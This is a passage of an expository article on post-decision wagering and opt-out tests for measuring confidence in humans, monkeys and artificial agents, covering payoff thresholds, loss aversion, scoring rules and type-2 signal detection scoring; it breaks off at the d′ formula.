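# Post-decision wagering and opt-out tests of confidence in artificial agents

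## What the two tests ask and where they come from

Post-decision wagering and opt-out testing are two methods for measuring how confident a subject is in its answers without asking it how confident it is. Both come from psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical stimuli, and from research on animal memory. Experimenters devised them for patients with brain damage, people who had learned a rule they could not state, dolphins and monkeys, whose reports they distrusted or could not get. Researchers have since applied them to artificial agents, both neural networks trained on a single task and language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage. In all these cases, confidence means the subject's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, whether stated or only implied by its choices.

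In a wagering trial, a faint pattern of stripes either appears on a screen or does not, and the subject answers "present" or "absent". Before learning whether the answer was right, the subject bets one or two coins on it. The experimenter then reveals the outcome and pays out the stake or takes it away. This bet is called a post-decision wager because the subject has already committed to an answer when placing it.

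In an opt-out trial, the subject can take a safe option instead of answering. For example, the subject may see a cloud of dots drifting left or right, with many of the dots moving at random. Choosing "left" or "right" earns a full reward if correct and nothing if wrong, while the safe option always earns a somewhat smaller reward. When the subject takes the safe option, the experimenter does not learn what it would have answered. The experimenter therefore omits the safe option on some trials, called forced trials, to measure how well the subject does when it must answer. With artificial agents, the opt-out often takes another form, such as abstaining, delegating the question to another system or asking for help.

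Each test needs a payoff matrix, a table of gains and losses for every combination of choice and outcome. For the two trials above it could look like this:

| Test | Choice | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager | Low bet | +1 | −1 |
| Wager | High bet | +2 | −2 |
| Opt-out | Answer | 1 | 0 |
| Opt-out | Safe option | 0.8 (no answer given) | 0.8 (no answer given) |

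Psychologists score the answers and the bets separately. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024) set out the usual terms in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure awareness. The type-1 task is the detection or discrimination itself, and the type-2 task is the subject's judgment about its own decision. Type-1 performance is how well the agent answers, and type-2 performance is how well its bets, refusals or ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent can be good at either one and bad at the other, as when a poor student knows exactly which of her answers are wrong.

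Metacognitive sensitivity, which is easily confused with calibration, is the degree to which an agent's confidence is higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones, whatever its average confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers, so a calibrated agent is right on 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence.

To illustrate the difference, suppose agents A and B answer the same 100 questions, 50 in geography and 50 in chemistry. Each gets 45 geography questions and 30 chemistry questions right, and each bets high whenever its confidence exceeds 75 percent. Agent A has 90 percent confidence in its geography answers and 60 percent in its chemistry answers, matching its accuracy in each subject. Agent B has 99 percent confidence in geography and 70 percent in chemistry. Both therefore bet high on geography and low on chemistry,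 so their betting records are identical. Each bets high on 45 of its 75 right answers (60 percent) and 5 of its 25 wrong ones (20 percent).

Both agents show sensitivity in this record, but only A is calibrated. Agent B puts its risk of error in geography at one in a hundred when it is one in ten. Nobody could learn this from the bets, because a high bet shows only that confidence was above some threshold. An agent can also be calibrated without being sensitive. If it had 75 percent confidence in every one of these answers, it would be calibrated over the whole set, but its bets would all be the same and would give no information about which answers were wrong.

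### The wagering experiments of 2007

Researchers used wagers on perceptual judgments before the 2007 paper that made them well known. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) mentions two experiments from 2001. In one, Kunimoto, Miller and Pashler had healthy adults place small wagers on visual discriminations. In the other, Ruffman and colleagues had three-year-olds bet counters, exchangeable for stickers, on where a character in a story would go. In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed wagering as an objective measure of awareness. They reasoned that a person who knows a decision is correct will place the larger bet on it, so someone who answers well above chance without betting more on the correct answers must lack awareness that those answers are correct.

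Their most striking subject was a patient known as GY, who has blindsight. Because of damage to the visual part of his brain, he can locate a light or report the direction of a moving bar but denies seeing anything and insists that he is guessing. *Betting on Consciousness*, by Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff, reports that when GY had to say whether a small, faint grating was present, he was right on 70 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. After each answer he bet one or two units of money. He placed the high bet on only 48 percent of his correct choices, although he bet high when he was consciously aware of the stimulus. A type-2 score, which measures how well his bets separated correct answers from mistakes, also requires the share of high bets on his mistakes.

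In the second experiment, on artificial grammar, healthy volunteers memorised strings of letters such as XMTVR. The experimenters then told them that the strings followed a complicated set of rules, without saying what the rules were, and asked them to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. The volunteers were right 81 percent of the time. They bet high after 45 percent of their correct judgments and 32 percent of their wrong ones.

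Treating these percentages as if they came from one pool of trials gives a rough estimate of what the volunteers gave up by not always betting high. With stakes of one and two, a person who is right 81 percent of the time and always bets high earns an average of 1.24 units per trial. Betting as the volunteers did yields about 0.92, a quarter less. (Persaud gives the stakes as 1 or 2, and Scientific American's *Consciousness May Be a Sure Bet* gives them as $2 or $4, but the ratio is the same.) The bets did track accuracy slightly. Under the same assumption, answers with high bets were right about 86 percent of the time and answers with low bets about 78 percent. This is weak sensitivity, lower than the volunteers' accuracy would lead one to expect.

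The third experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which a player turns over cards from four decks. Each card wins or loses money, and two of the decks are profitable in the long run, though the player does not know which. Participants bet $20 or $40 on each card before turning it. They nearly always worked out which decks were good, but according to Dobbs and colleagues they usually turned at least 30 cards from those decks before they began to bet aggressively. In a variant, the experimenters stopped players at every tenth trial and asked for everything they knew about the game and the decks. This eliminated the delay between choosing well and betting well.

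Persaud, McLeod and Cowey preferred bets to reports because, they argue, asking people about their awareness can alter it, while a wager does not. Persaud adds that people have little reason to report their confidence precisely, and some will keep quiet about a hunch for fear of looking foolish. Money gives them a reason to use what they know. People also interpret the questions differently. "Did you see the pattern?" has no agreed meaning, and one person's 8 out of 10 may not equal another's. With wagering, participants only need to understand how to place a bet. Persaud also told Scientific American that confidence ratings force people to look inward and compare the present decision with others, which tests whether they are aware of their awareness.

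The advantage is real but smaller than the 2007 paper claimed. Bets also reflect people's attitudes to money. Someone may bet low at even odds because they dislike losing rather than because they doubt their answer, and the choice of payoffs has to address this flaw. Researchers also disagree about whether any bet measures awareness. The three experiments do establish that type-1 and type-2 performance can diverge in people, and that an experimenter can observe the gap without asking about inner states.

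### Monkeys that may decline

Researchers developed the opt-out test because animals cannot fill in a rating scale. Hampton's 2009 review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, traces the first animal report to a dolphin that J. D. Smith and colleagues tested in 1995. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one, and the dolphin pressed it mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz, where it made its errors. But pitch itself predicts the errors, so the dolphin could have learned to avoid certain pitches. Pitch is a surface cue here, meaning a feature of the question that predicts difficulty without any assessment of the agent's own state.

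Hampton lists the minimum requirements for a laboratory demonstration of metacognition (the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes). The animal must perform a primary behaviour that the experimenter can score and that varies in accuracy. It must also show a secondary behaviour, such as skipping a question, from which the experimenter can infer monitoring. The experimenter must explicitly check that the two are correlated. He stresses that an animal may meet all these requirements through quite different mechanisms, some of which involve no introspection.

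*Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001) reported an experiment on memory. A monkey saw an image and then waited. On two-thirds of the trials, it could then choose either to take a memory test, in which it had to pick out the image it had seen, or to decline. On the remaining third, it had to take the test. If the monkey declined, it always got a food pellet. If it took the test and answered correctly, it got a peanut, which monkeys like better. It got nothing for a wrong answer, as the psychiatrist Raj Persaud noted in *Times Higher Education*.

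The monkeys chose whether to take the test before the test images appeared, so they could not decline merely because they were hesitating between the images. They declined more often after long delays, when memory had faded, and they were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they were forced to take.

Later work has supported the basic finding. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) tested six monkeys, which were more accurate when they could decline the test than when they could not. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), also with six monkeys, found that they judged their memory accurately both during the delay and at the moment of the test. Monkeys can also bet on an answer after giving it. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*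 summarises an experiment in which Kornell, Son and Terrace let monkeys touch one of two icons after each answer. One icon gave a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for an error, and the other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

The cleanest comparison of free with forced trials comes from work on perception. In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) trained two rhesus monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. They varied the strength of the motion (the percentage of dots moving together) and the viewing time, from 100 to 900 milliseconds. After the dots disappeared, the monkey waited, then reported the direction by moving its eyes to one of two targets. On a random half of the trials, a third target, the sure target, appeared during the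 wait, at least half a second after the motion ended. Choosing it guaranteed about 80 percent of the reward for a correct answer. An error brought no reward and a short time-out.

Kiani and Shadlen classify this task as a form of post-decision wagering because the monkey has to decide about the motion before it knows whether the sure target will appear. Structurally, it is an opt-out test, since the monkey has not yet given an answer when it is offered the safe reward and never gives one if it takes it. The timing matters more than the label, because the monkey could not know during the motion whether the sure target would be offered, and so had no reason to watch more carefully on some trials than on others.

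The monkeys chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they were offered the sure target but declined it, they judged the direction more accurately than on trials where it was not offered, at almost every motion strength and viewing time.

The example of agent A shows why this comparison matters so much. Agent A scores 75 percent when it must answer all 100 questions. When allowed to decline, it could refuse every chemistry question and score 90 percent on the rest. It would gain fifteen percentage points just by recognising the topic, so a rise in overall accuracy is weak evidence that an agent uses anything beyond a surface cue. The rise disappears if the experimenter compares geography only with geography.

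Suppose that a monkey, at one fixed strength of motion and one viewing time, gets 70 of 100 forced trials right. On 100 free trials it answers 60 times and declines 40. If it declines based on the strength of the motion alone, its refusals within this set are random, and it should get about 42 of its 60 answers right, which is still 70 percent. Suppose it gets 50 right instead, or 83 percent. Because the free trials were chosen at random, the monkey would have got about 70 of them right if it had been forced to answer them all. It got 50 right among those it accepted, so it would have got about 20 right among the 40 it declined, which is chance level. Since the strength of the motion was the same throughout, something else that differed from trial to trial was guiding the refusals. The experimenter could not make this calculation without forced trials.

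Dot patterns with the same nominal strength still differ, and by chance some are clearer than others. These differences could have explained the advantage, so Kiani and Shadlen repeated identical patterns on a subset of trials, and the advantage persisted. They concluded that the information about difficulty came partly from variability inside the animal, which makes the same evidence more reliable on one occasion than on another.

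They also looked for that variability in the brain by recording from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal cortex, where firing rates follow the accumulation of evidence for one direction or the other. When a monkey went on to take the sure target, the firing had usually settled at an intermediate level before the target appeared. Fluctuations around the average for a given motion also helped predict the choice. A simple model accounted for the behaviour. In it, the monkey takes the sure target when accumulated evidence and elapsed time together imply too low a chance of success. Kiani and Shadlen fitted the model's three parameters to how often the monkeys took the sure target and to their accuracy on trials without it. The model then predicted, without further fitting, how accurate the monkeys would be when they turned down the sure target.

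They conclude that the mechanism "removes the need to resort to metacognitive explanations", but leave open that an animal with a subjective sense of certainty might base it on such signals. Researchers have long disputed how much animals' refusals reveal about introspection. For machine testing, though, it is already clear that a subject can pass the free-versus-forced comparison, with matched and even identical stimuli, using a fairly simple signal.

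### When the subject is a machine

Part of the opt-out test is easier to run on artificial agents than on animals. A monkey's internal state changes between trials, so an experimenter cannot repeat a trial exactly, even with identical dots. With a network whose parameters are fixed, the experimenter can return to the same starting point and run an item once with the safe option and once without it. If the agent declines the item in the first run, the second run provides a forced answer to that same item, so the experimenter does not have to infer one from a matched group. However, language models commonly draw their words at random from a probability distribution, so one rerun is only one sample. Adding the safe option also changes the text that the model receives, which may change its answer.

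An experimenter with access to an artificial network can also read every unit on every trial, whereas Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 neurons out of a vast population. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a network that learned by reward to judge orientations, with a sure option like the one the monkeys had. Its decisions and its confidence shared an internal variable, and the researchers also examined single units much as one would examine neurons. For a language model, the most convenient internal quantity to use is the answer-token probability, the probability that the model assigns to the token (a word or piece of a word) expressing its answer. Experimenters can use it as a separate measure of confidence to compare with the model's bets or its verbal confidence, the rating it gives in words or numbers when asked.

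A food reward such as a peanut has value to a monkey, and reward in a network trained by reinforcement adjusts the parameters and so shapes later choices. But an experimenter who writes in a prompt that a correct answer earns two points usually gives the model no reward, since no points exist and its parameters stay the same. The model's choices may still follow the stated payoffs, or may ignore them, so a low bet cannot count as a sign of low confidence until the experimenter has checked. Persaud's argument that betting avoids the ambiguities of language is also much weaker here, because the bet is itself made in language that the model may interpret in more than one way.

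Unlike Hampton's monkeys, a language model may well have learned from published accounts of blindsight, gambling tasks and monkeys that decline tests. It could then bet low on questions that look hard because sensible subjects do so in those accounts, without assessing its own chance of being right. An unfamiliar payoff matrix or a disguised version of the task makes this less likely. A stronger protection, already used in the monkey experiments, is to hold the apparent difficulty of the questions fixed and check whether the model still declines the ones it would have answered wrongly.

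## Choosing the payoffs

The payoffs of a wager or an opt-out test set the confidence threshold at which the agent changes its choice. If the agent's confidence is always above or always below that threshold, it makes the same choice on every trial, however well its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Experimenters therefore have to work out in advance what an agent with a given confidence would choose. The simplest case is a risk-neutral agent, which chooses the option with the higher average payoff.

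### The opt-out threshold

Suppose that a right answer gains R, a wrong one costs L and the safe option pays S. An agent with confidence p that answers gains R with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. Answering beats the safe option when

pR − (1 − p)L > S, that is, when p > (S + L) / (R + L).

The fraction on the right is the predicted indifference point, the confidence at which the agent is equally likely to answer or decline. Real agents are noisy, so they shift gradually from declining to answering as confidence rises through this point.

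With R = 1, L = 0 and S = 0.7, the threshold is 0.70. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, which adapts the monkeys' dot task for a neural network, sets the reward for the sure option at 0.7 times the reward for a correct choice. With R = 1, L = 3 and S = 0, the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. An exam has these payoffs if it gives one mark for a right answer, takes off three for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank.

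Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the threshold. The exam gives 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. Adding 3 to each payoff and dividing by 4 changes these to 1, 0 and 0.75. A risk-neutral agent should treat the two versions identically. A subject that dislikes losses will leave more blanks in the version with penalties, so running both is an easy way to test whether the subject weighs losses more heavily than equal gains.

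Unintended penalties also move the threshold, such as the time-out after each error in the monkeys' dot task. If waiting were as bad for a monkey as losing a tenth of the reward, L would be 0.1, and a safe payoff of 0.7 would give a threshold of about 0.73 instead of 0.70. A passing remark in a language model's prompt that mistakes are dangerous may likewise add a loss of unknown size.

The threshold must also lie within the range of the agent's confidence. On a two-choice question, an agent that gives the answer it thinks likelier always has confidence of at least 0.5, so with L = 0 it gains nothing by taking a safe payoff under 0.5. An agent that is at least 95 percent confident in every answer will never take a safe payoff of 0.7. The experimenter can roughly estimate accuracy from a pilot run of forced trials and choose S accordingly.

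A single value of S shows only whether the agent's confidence is above or below one threshold, but several values can narrow the range. With R = 1 and L = 0, the threshold equals S, so an agent that answers a question when the safe option is worth 0.7 but declines it at 0.8 has confidence between 0.7 and 0.8. An experimenter can put the same question to a fixed network at every value of S.

### Why even-money bets fail

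Persaud, McLeod and Cowey's subjects won or lost the amount they had staked. If p is the probability that the decision is correct, a stake of s earns ps − (1 − p)s = s(2p − 1) on average. The high bet therefore has the higher average payoff whenever p exceeds 0.5. In a two-choice task, that means every trial except those where the agent has no idea which answer is correct, when both bets average zero.

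Suppose an agent has 95 percent confidence in half of its answers and 55 percent in the rest, and can stake one or two units on each. On the doubtful answers, the low bet earns an average of 0.1 and the high bet 0.2, so the agent bets high on every answer. Because it bets high whether it is right or wrong, its measured type-2 sensitivity is zero, and it appears unaware of a difference in confidence that it does represent. An experimenter who counts only how often right answers get a high bet will conclude that the agent is fully aware, but would conclude the same about an agent with 75 percent confidence in every answer.

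Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris published this critique in 2008. According to the summary in *Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010), always betting high earns as much as any other strategy if accuracy is at chance and more if accuracy is above chance, whether or not the knowledge behind the answers is conscious.

Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015) point out in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness* that always betting high is not the only best strategy, because a subject who bets low only when its confidence is exactly 0.5 expects to earn just as much. They prove that even-money wagers separate "no awareness" from "some awareness" if and only if the subject is rational, risk-neutral and free of bias, where bias means expectations about the next signal that come from earlier trials. (Such bias matters less when measuring confidence, since expectations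 are a legitimate part of an agent's estimate that it is right.) The design is still flawed. It depends on the subject betting low when it has no reason to prefer either bet, and it does not distinguish an answer held with 51 percent confidence from one held with 99 percent.

Clifford and colleagues also built a model of GY, the blindsight patient, in which a single sensory signal drove both his answers and his bets. Persaud reports that the model reproduced GY's behaviour. But he argues that if GY used the same information for both, he made good use of it when answering but not when betting, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. A dislike of losing money can also make a person bet cautiously, so GY's poor bets don't by themselves show that he lacked awareness.

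People do not bet like the ideal bettor. Sandberg and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Schurger and Sher in which only 2 of more than 100 participants adopted the best strategy, even when encouraged to bet high. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, mention an experiment by Shields and colleagues with stakes of one, two or three tokens. Participants were more accurate when they made medium bets than low ones, though at even odds anyone with some confidence should have staked all three tokens. Even-money bets can therefore be informative with people, but only because people bet badly, and the experimenter does not know what threshold they are using. A network that has learned to maximise its reward may bet optimally, in which case its even-money bets would not be informative.

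When a question has four options, the most likely answer may have a probability as low as 0.25. Confidence can then fall on either side of the even-money threshold of 0.5, so an ideal bettor has reason to use both low and high stakes. Sandberg and colleagues' participants identified which of four shapes had appeared for 16 to 192 milliseconds, and those in the wagering group then bet 5, 10, 15 or 20 imaginary euros. At even odds, an ideal bettor would stake 5 when its confidence was below 0.5 and 20 when it was above, and would never choose 10 or 15. Its bets would therefore show only whether its confidence was above or below 0.5, and if the questions were easy enough, it would still bet high on all of them.

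Unequal odds solve the problem for any number of options. Suppose the high bet wins 3 or loses 5, the low bet wins 1 or loses 1, and the agent's answer is correct with probability p. The high bet has an expected value of 3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5, and the low bet has an expected value of 2p − 1, so the high bet is better when p is above 2/3. In general, the threshold is the extra loss from betting high divided by the sum of the extra loss and the extra gain, which here is 4/(4 + 2). The opt-out rule is a special case in which the low bet gives S whether or not the answer is correct.

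### When losses weigh more than gains

Economists call a person loss-averse if losing a sum matters more to them than winning the same sum. If losses count double, the high bet above feels like a win of 3 or a loss of 10, and the low bet like a win of 1 or a loss of 2. The high bet is then worth 13p − 10 and the low bet 3p − 2, so the threshold rises from 2/3 to 0.80. An agent with 75 percent confidence now bets low where it would have bet high, although its confidence has not changed.

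The same weighting raises the even-money threshold from 0.5 to 2/3. This may be why wagering works with humans, since loss aversion moves the threshold into the range of confidence that people have in a two-choice task. Schurger and Sher argued along these lines. Persaud explains that a person who is guessing expects to gain nothing from either stake, so loss aversion can explain why she would bet low, but expected gain cannot. However, the threshold then depends on how loss-averse the bettor is, so two people with identical confidence can leave different betting records.

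In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan (2010) measured the effect in thirteen people. Participants saw strings of four letters, partly hidden by a mask, and judged whether each was a word. The researchers first found how long each person needed to see a string to be right 79 percent of the time, then showed the strings for 100, 80 or 50 percent of that duration. After each judgment, the participant bet on it at even odds. The low bet was always 50 pence, and the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. To keep these stakes affordable, the researchers settled only one randomly chosen trial per block.

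A risk-neutral bettor would ignore the size of the high stake, since the threshold is 0.5 in every block. A bettor who weighs every loss double would also ignore it, because the extra loss and the extra gain grow in proportion. In Fleming and Dolan's model, the felt weight of a loss therefore grows faster with its size than that of a gain, which makes people more cautious as the stakes rise.

Their participants behaved this way. As the high stake grew, they bet high on a smaller share of their correct answers, even at the longest exposure, while their accuracy on the words stayed the same. A model with a separate parameter for loss aversion fitted the bets much better than one without it, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. Estimates of the parameter ranged from 1.94 to 4.53 across participants, with an average of 2.74. This spread matters when comparing individuals, because if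 the parameter simply multiplied losses, the most loss-averse participant would need about 82 percent confidence to bet high at even odds, and the least loss-averse about 66 percent.

Fleming and Dolan then checked whether the change in the bets came from sensitivity or from the criterion, the confidence a person requires before betting high. A stricter criterion makes high bets rarer after both right and wrong answers. Most of the change was in the criterion, as the model predicted. For the briefest strings, however, sensitivity also fell, although the model had predicted a slight rise. A standard score for sensitivity, which is zero when bets are unrelated to correctness, dropped from 0.91 with a £1 stake to 0.50 with a £10 stake. Fleming and Dolan suggest that a large stake may interfere with how people monitor their own performance on hard trials, but they leave the question open.

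The criterion effect is better established than the drop in sensitivity. It follows from the model and held at every exposure, whereas the drop in sensitivity appeared in one condition of an experiment with thirteen people. The criterion effect is enough to undermine a count of high bets as a measure of awareness. Fleming and Dolan point out that an experimenter could raise or lower a share of high bets like GY's just by changing the stakes. The drop in sensitivity, if real, is a bigger problem, because even a score designed to ignore caution may then depend on the stakes.

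Fleming and Dolan compare their result with Higham's 2007 work on a scholastic aptitude test that allowed people to leave questions blank. When the penalty for errors went up, scores went down because people became more cautious about answering. The comparison is imperfect because a larger penalty also raises the opt-out threshold for a risk-neutral agent, so leaving more blanks is partly the correct response. In the word experiment, bettors became more cautious even though the best threshold stayed the same.

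Dienes and Seth looked at differences between people instead of between stakes. Seventy students learned an artificial grammar, as in Persaud's experiment, and classified new strings. Forty of them bet one or two sweets on each classification, and the other thirty said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Dienes and Seth also asked fifty of the students how much they would pay for one of ten tickets in a lottery with a £10 prize and in another with a £100 prize. They treated lower offers as a sign of greater risk aversion.

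The two groups were about equally accurate, at 65 and 67 percent, but the bettors chose the low option on 63 percent of trials and the verbal group on only 46 percent. Among the bettors, type-2 sensitivity had a correlation of 0.52 with the sum they offered for the tickets, meaning that more risk-averse students tended to score lower. The verbal group showed no significant correlation. The money-like incentive did not improve precision either. Accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher on high bets than on low ones, and 15.2 points higher on "sure" answers than on guesses. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, but it gives no support to the claim that wagers detect knowledge that verbal reports miss.

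### Betting on the answer or on a card

Schurger and Sher proposed letting the participant choose whether the accuracy of the answer or a coin flip should settle the trial. Dienes and Seth tested a version they call no-loss gambling. Thirty students classified strings as before. After each classification, the student picked one of two shuffled cards, only one of which had "SWEET" on its face, and then bet on either the classification or the card. The student won a sweet if the bet succeeded and lost nothing if it failed.

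Loss aversion and other attitudes to risk don't affect the choice here. Both bets offer the same prize or nothing, so however much the student values a sweet, the better bet is the one more likely to win it.

The students bet on the card on 28 percent of trials. Their classifications were right 75 percent of the time when they bet on them and 58 percent when they bet on the card. Since 58 percent is above chance, they would have won more sweets by always betting on their classifications, and Dienes and Seth infer that they had knowledge they were unaware of. One could also describe the students as underconfident on those trials.

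Dienes and Seth report almost no correlation (0.04) between this gap and risk aversion, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.11, and conclude that they can rule out any appreciable influence. That interval looks too narrow. The usual formula for thirty people gives roughly −0.33 to 0.39, which is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. The method's logic supports it better than this correlation does.

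No-loss gambling shares one weakness with even-money wagers. The card wins half the time, so an ideal player of a two-choice task will bet on its own answer whenever its confidence is even slightly above 0.5. Dienes and Seth told students who saw no difference between the bets to take the card, which settles ties but doesn't change the threshold. They also suggest raising the threshold by changing the mix of cards. If two out of three cards carry the prize, a player should bet on its own answer only when its confidence exceeds 2/3. This matches the threshold of the +3/−5 wager without that wager's sensitivity to losses.

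The random device makes this possible. Ferraioli and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can strictly reward a subject for revealing whether it is aware, whatever its attitude to risk. But their proof assumes that the payment depends only on the subject's declaration and the signal, so it doesn't cover a scheme that also draws a card.

### Graded stakes

A risk-neutral agent's choice of stake could in principle reveal its confidence, rather than only which side of a threshold it falls on, if each further increase in the stake is offered on worse terms than the last. At even odds, a stake s between 0 and 1 has expected value s(2p − 1). This is linear in s, so the agent stakes 1 when its confidence p is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. Other fixed odds only change this threshold.

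One rule that does this pays 2s − s² if the answer is right and takes s² if it is wrong. The average payoff is

p(2s − s²) − (1 − p)s² = 2ps − s².

The slope of the expected payoff with respect to s is 2p − 2s, which is zero at s = p and negative beyond it, so the best stake equals the agent's confidence. The expected payoff at that stake is p², and any other stake earns (s − p)² less. An agent with 80 percent confidence that stakes 0.7 earns only 0.01 points less than it could, so the incentive to be precise is weak.

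The reward for being right also matters. One could instead penalise the agent by the squared distance between its stake and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The best stake would still be p, but the agent could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and staking nothing on it. Under the rule above, the best attainable payoff is p², so the agent does best by giving its likeliest answer. Checking any such rule for this loophole is worthwhile before using it to train a network, which may learn to exploit it.

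Ferraioli and colleagues give another rule under which a risk-neutral subject does best by reporting its true confidence. For a report x of at least one half, the subject wins 1.5x² − x³ if correct and loses x³ if wrong. They note that the rule can be corrected for loss aversion if the experimenter knows how strong the aversion is. Without that correction, graded payoffs are as vulnerable to it as simple bets. For example, under the quadratic rule, an agent with 80 percent confidence that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will stake 0.67.

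An agent's aversion to risk may depend on its wealth. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, every doubling is worth the same to it, and losing everything is infinitely bad. When it bets at even odds with confidence p, it chooses the fraction f of its wealth to stake by maximising p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). Setting the slope to zero gives p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), so f = 2p − 1. The stake then reveals the agent's confidence, p = (1 + f)/2. But at 80 percent confidence this agent stakes 60 percent of its wealth, whereas a risk-neutral one would stake all of it.

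People follow this rule poorly even when they have been told the probability. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly students of economics or finance and young finance professionals, $25 each to bet for half an hour on a simulated coin. The instructions stated that it would come up heads 60 percent of the time. The logarithmic rule prescribes staking 20 percent of the current balance on heads, so $5 to begin with, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. The average stake was 15 percent, which would imply a confidence of 57.5 percent, close to the truth. (The game had a maximum payout, which is a reason to bet somewhat less.)

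The average hides erratic play. Eighteen people staked their whole balance on a single flip, 41 bet on tails at least once, and 28 percent of the players went bust. Some raised their stakes after losing. The coin's probability never changed, so nearly all of this variation in stakes must have come from something else. An experimenter who inferred confidence from the individual bets would have found large swings in confidence when there was little reason for them. With a running balance, the results of earlier bets also affect later ones, so it is safer to give the agent the same balance on every trial and withhold the outcomes until the end.

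### Matching probabilities and lottery tickets

The mix of cards in no-loss gambling can be extended to measure confidence on a continuous scale. The agent answers and then states its matching probability, the number m between 0 and 1 at which it would be indifferent between a prize for being right and a lottery that wins the same prize with probability m. The experimenter then draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is greater than m, the agent plays a lottery that wins the prize with probability r. Otherwise, it gets the prize if its answer was right.

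Suppose the agent is 70 percent confident but names 0.9. If the draw is 0.8, the agent has to rely on its answer, with a 70 percent chance of the prize, when it could have had an 80 percent chance. If it names 0.5 and the draw is 0.6, it has to play a lottery with a 60 percent chance when its own answer had a 70 percent chance. Naming 0.7 gives the agent the better chance whatever the draw. Dienes and Seth describe a related idea from the philosopher D. H. Mellor, in which a person names the odds for a bet before learning the size of the stake and which side they must take.

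This method works for any attitude to risk, provided that the agent prefers a larger chance of the prize to a smaller one. The agent has to believe that the draw is fair and understand why an honest report gives it the best chance of the prize, which is a lot to expect of a child or a monkey. It also has to treat a 70 percent chance of having answered correctly as equal to a 70 percent lottery. Someone who enjoys betting on their own judgment will name too high a number, and someone who distrusts unknown odds will name too low a number. A further problem with language models is that naming m closely resembles stating confidence in words. An experimenter can stay closer to a betting test by offering the model a series of choices between betting on its answer and lotteries of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, and recording where it switches.

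Payment in lottery tickets applies the same principle to payoffs the experimenter has already designed. Each point adds one percentage point to the agent's chance of winning a single prize. Expected points are then proportional to the chance of winning, so an agent that wants the prize maximises them whatever its attitude to risk. The number of tickets cannot be negative, so the experimenter adds a fixed number to every outcome. For example, adding 5 to the +3/−5 and +1/−1 wagers gives 8 or 0 tickets for the high bet and 6 or 4 for the low one, and the threshold stays at 2/3. The agent must correctly combine the chance that its answer is right with the chance that its tickets win. It must also not regard the 5 added tickets as already its own, or it will treat the lower outcomes as losses again, so it is better to show only the final numbers of tickets.

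Matching probability is equivalent to the quadratic rule, with the payoff given as a chance of winning the prize. Under the matching procedure, an agent that names m wins the prize with probability (1 + 2m − m²)/2 if its answer is right and (1 − m²)/2 if it is wrong. These are the earlier quadratic payoffs with 1 added to each and the result halved. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which one the subject is more likely to understand.

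The derivations predict a language model's choices only if the model acts on the stated payoffs, and whether it does needs a separate test.

| Design | What the choice can reveal | What it assumes about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Whether confidence exceeds (S + L)/(R + L) | Risk-neutral |
| Even-money bet, two options | Nothing, unless the agent is loss-averse | Risk-neutral |
| Even-money bet, four options | Whether confidence exceeds 0.5 | Risk-neutral |
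| High +3/−5, low +1/−1 | Whether confidence exceeds 2/3 | Risk-neutral; no extra weight on losses |
| Own answer or a random card | Whether confidence exceeds the card's chance of winning | Wants the prize; trusts the shuffle |
| Stake s, win 2s − s² or lose s² | Confidence, equal to s | Risk-neutral; no extra weight on losses |
| Fraction f of wealth at even odds | Confidence, equal to (1 + f)/2, if at least 0.5 | Values wealth by its logarithm |
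| Matching probability | Confidence, equal to m | Wants the prize; understands and trusts the draw |

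## Scoring the bets and refusals

Suppose an agent answers 400 questions and bets on every answer. A high bet wins 3 points or loses 5, and a low bet wins or loses 1, so a risk-neutral agent should bet high when its confidence exceeds 2/3. The agent gets 280 answers right and bets as follows:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High bet | 210 | 36 | 246 |
| Low bet | 70 | 84 | 154 |
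| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers on which the agent bet high, here 210/280 = 0.75. The type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers on which it bet high, here 36/120 = 0.30.

Signal detection theory, the standard psychological model of decisions made on noisy evidence, combines the two rates into one score:

type-2 d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

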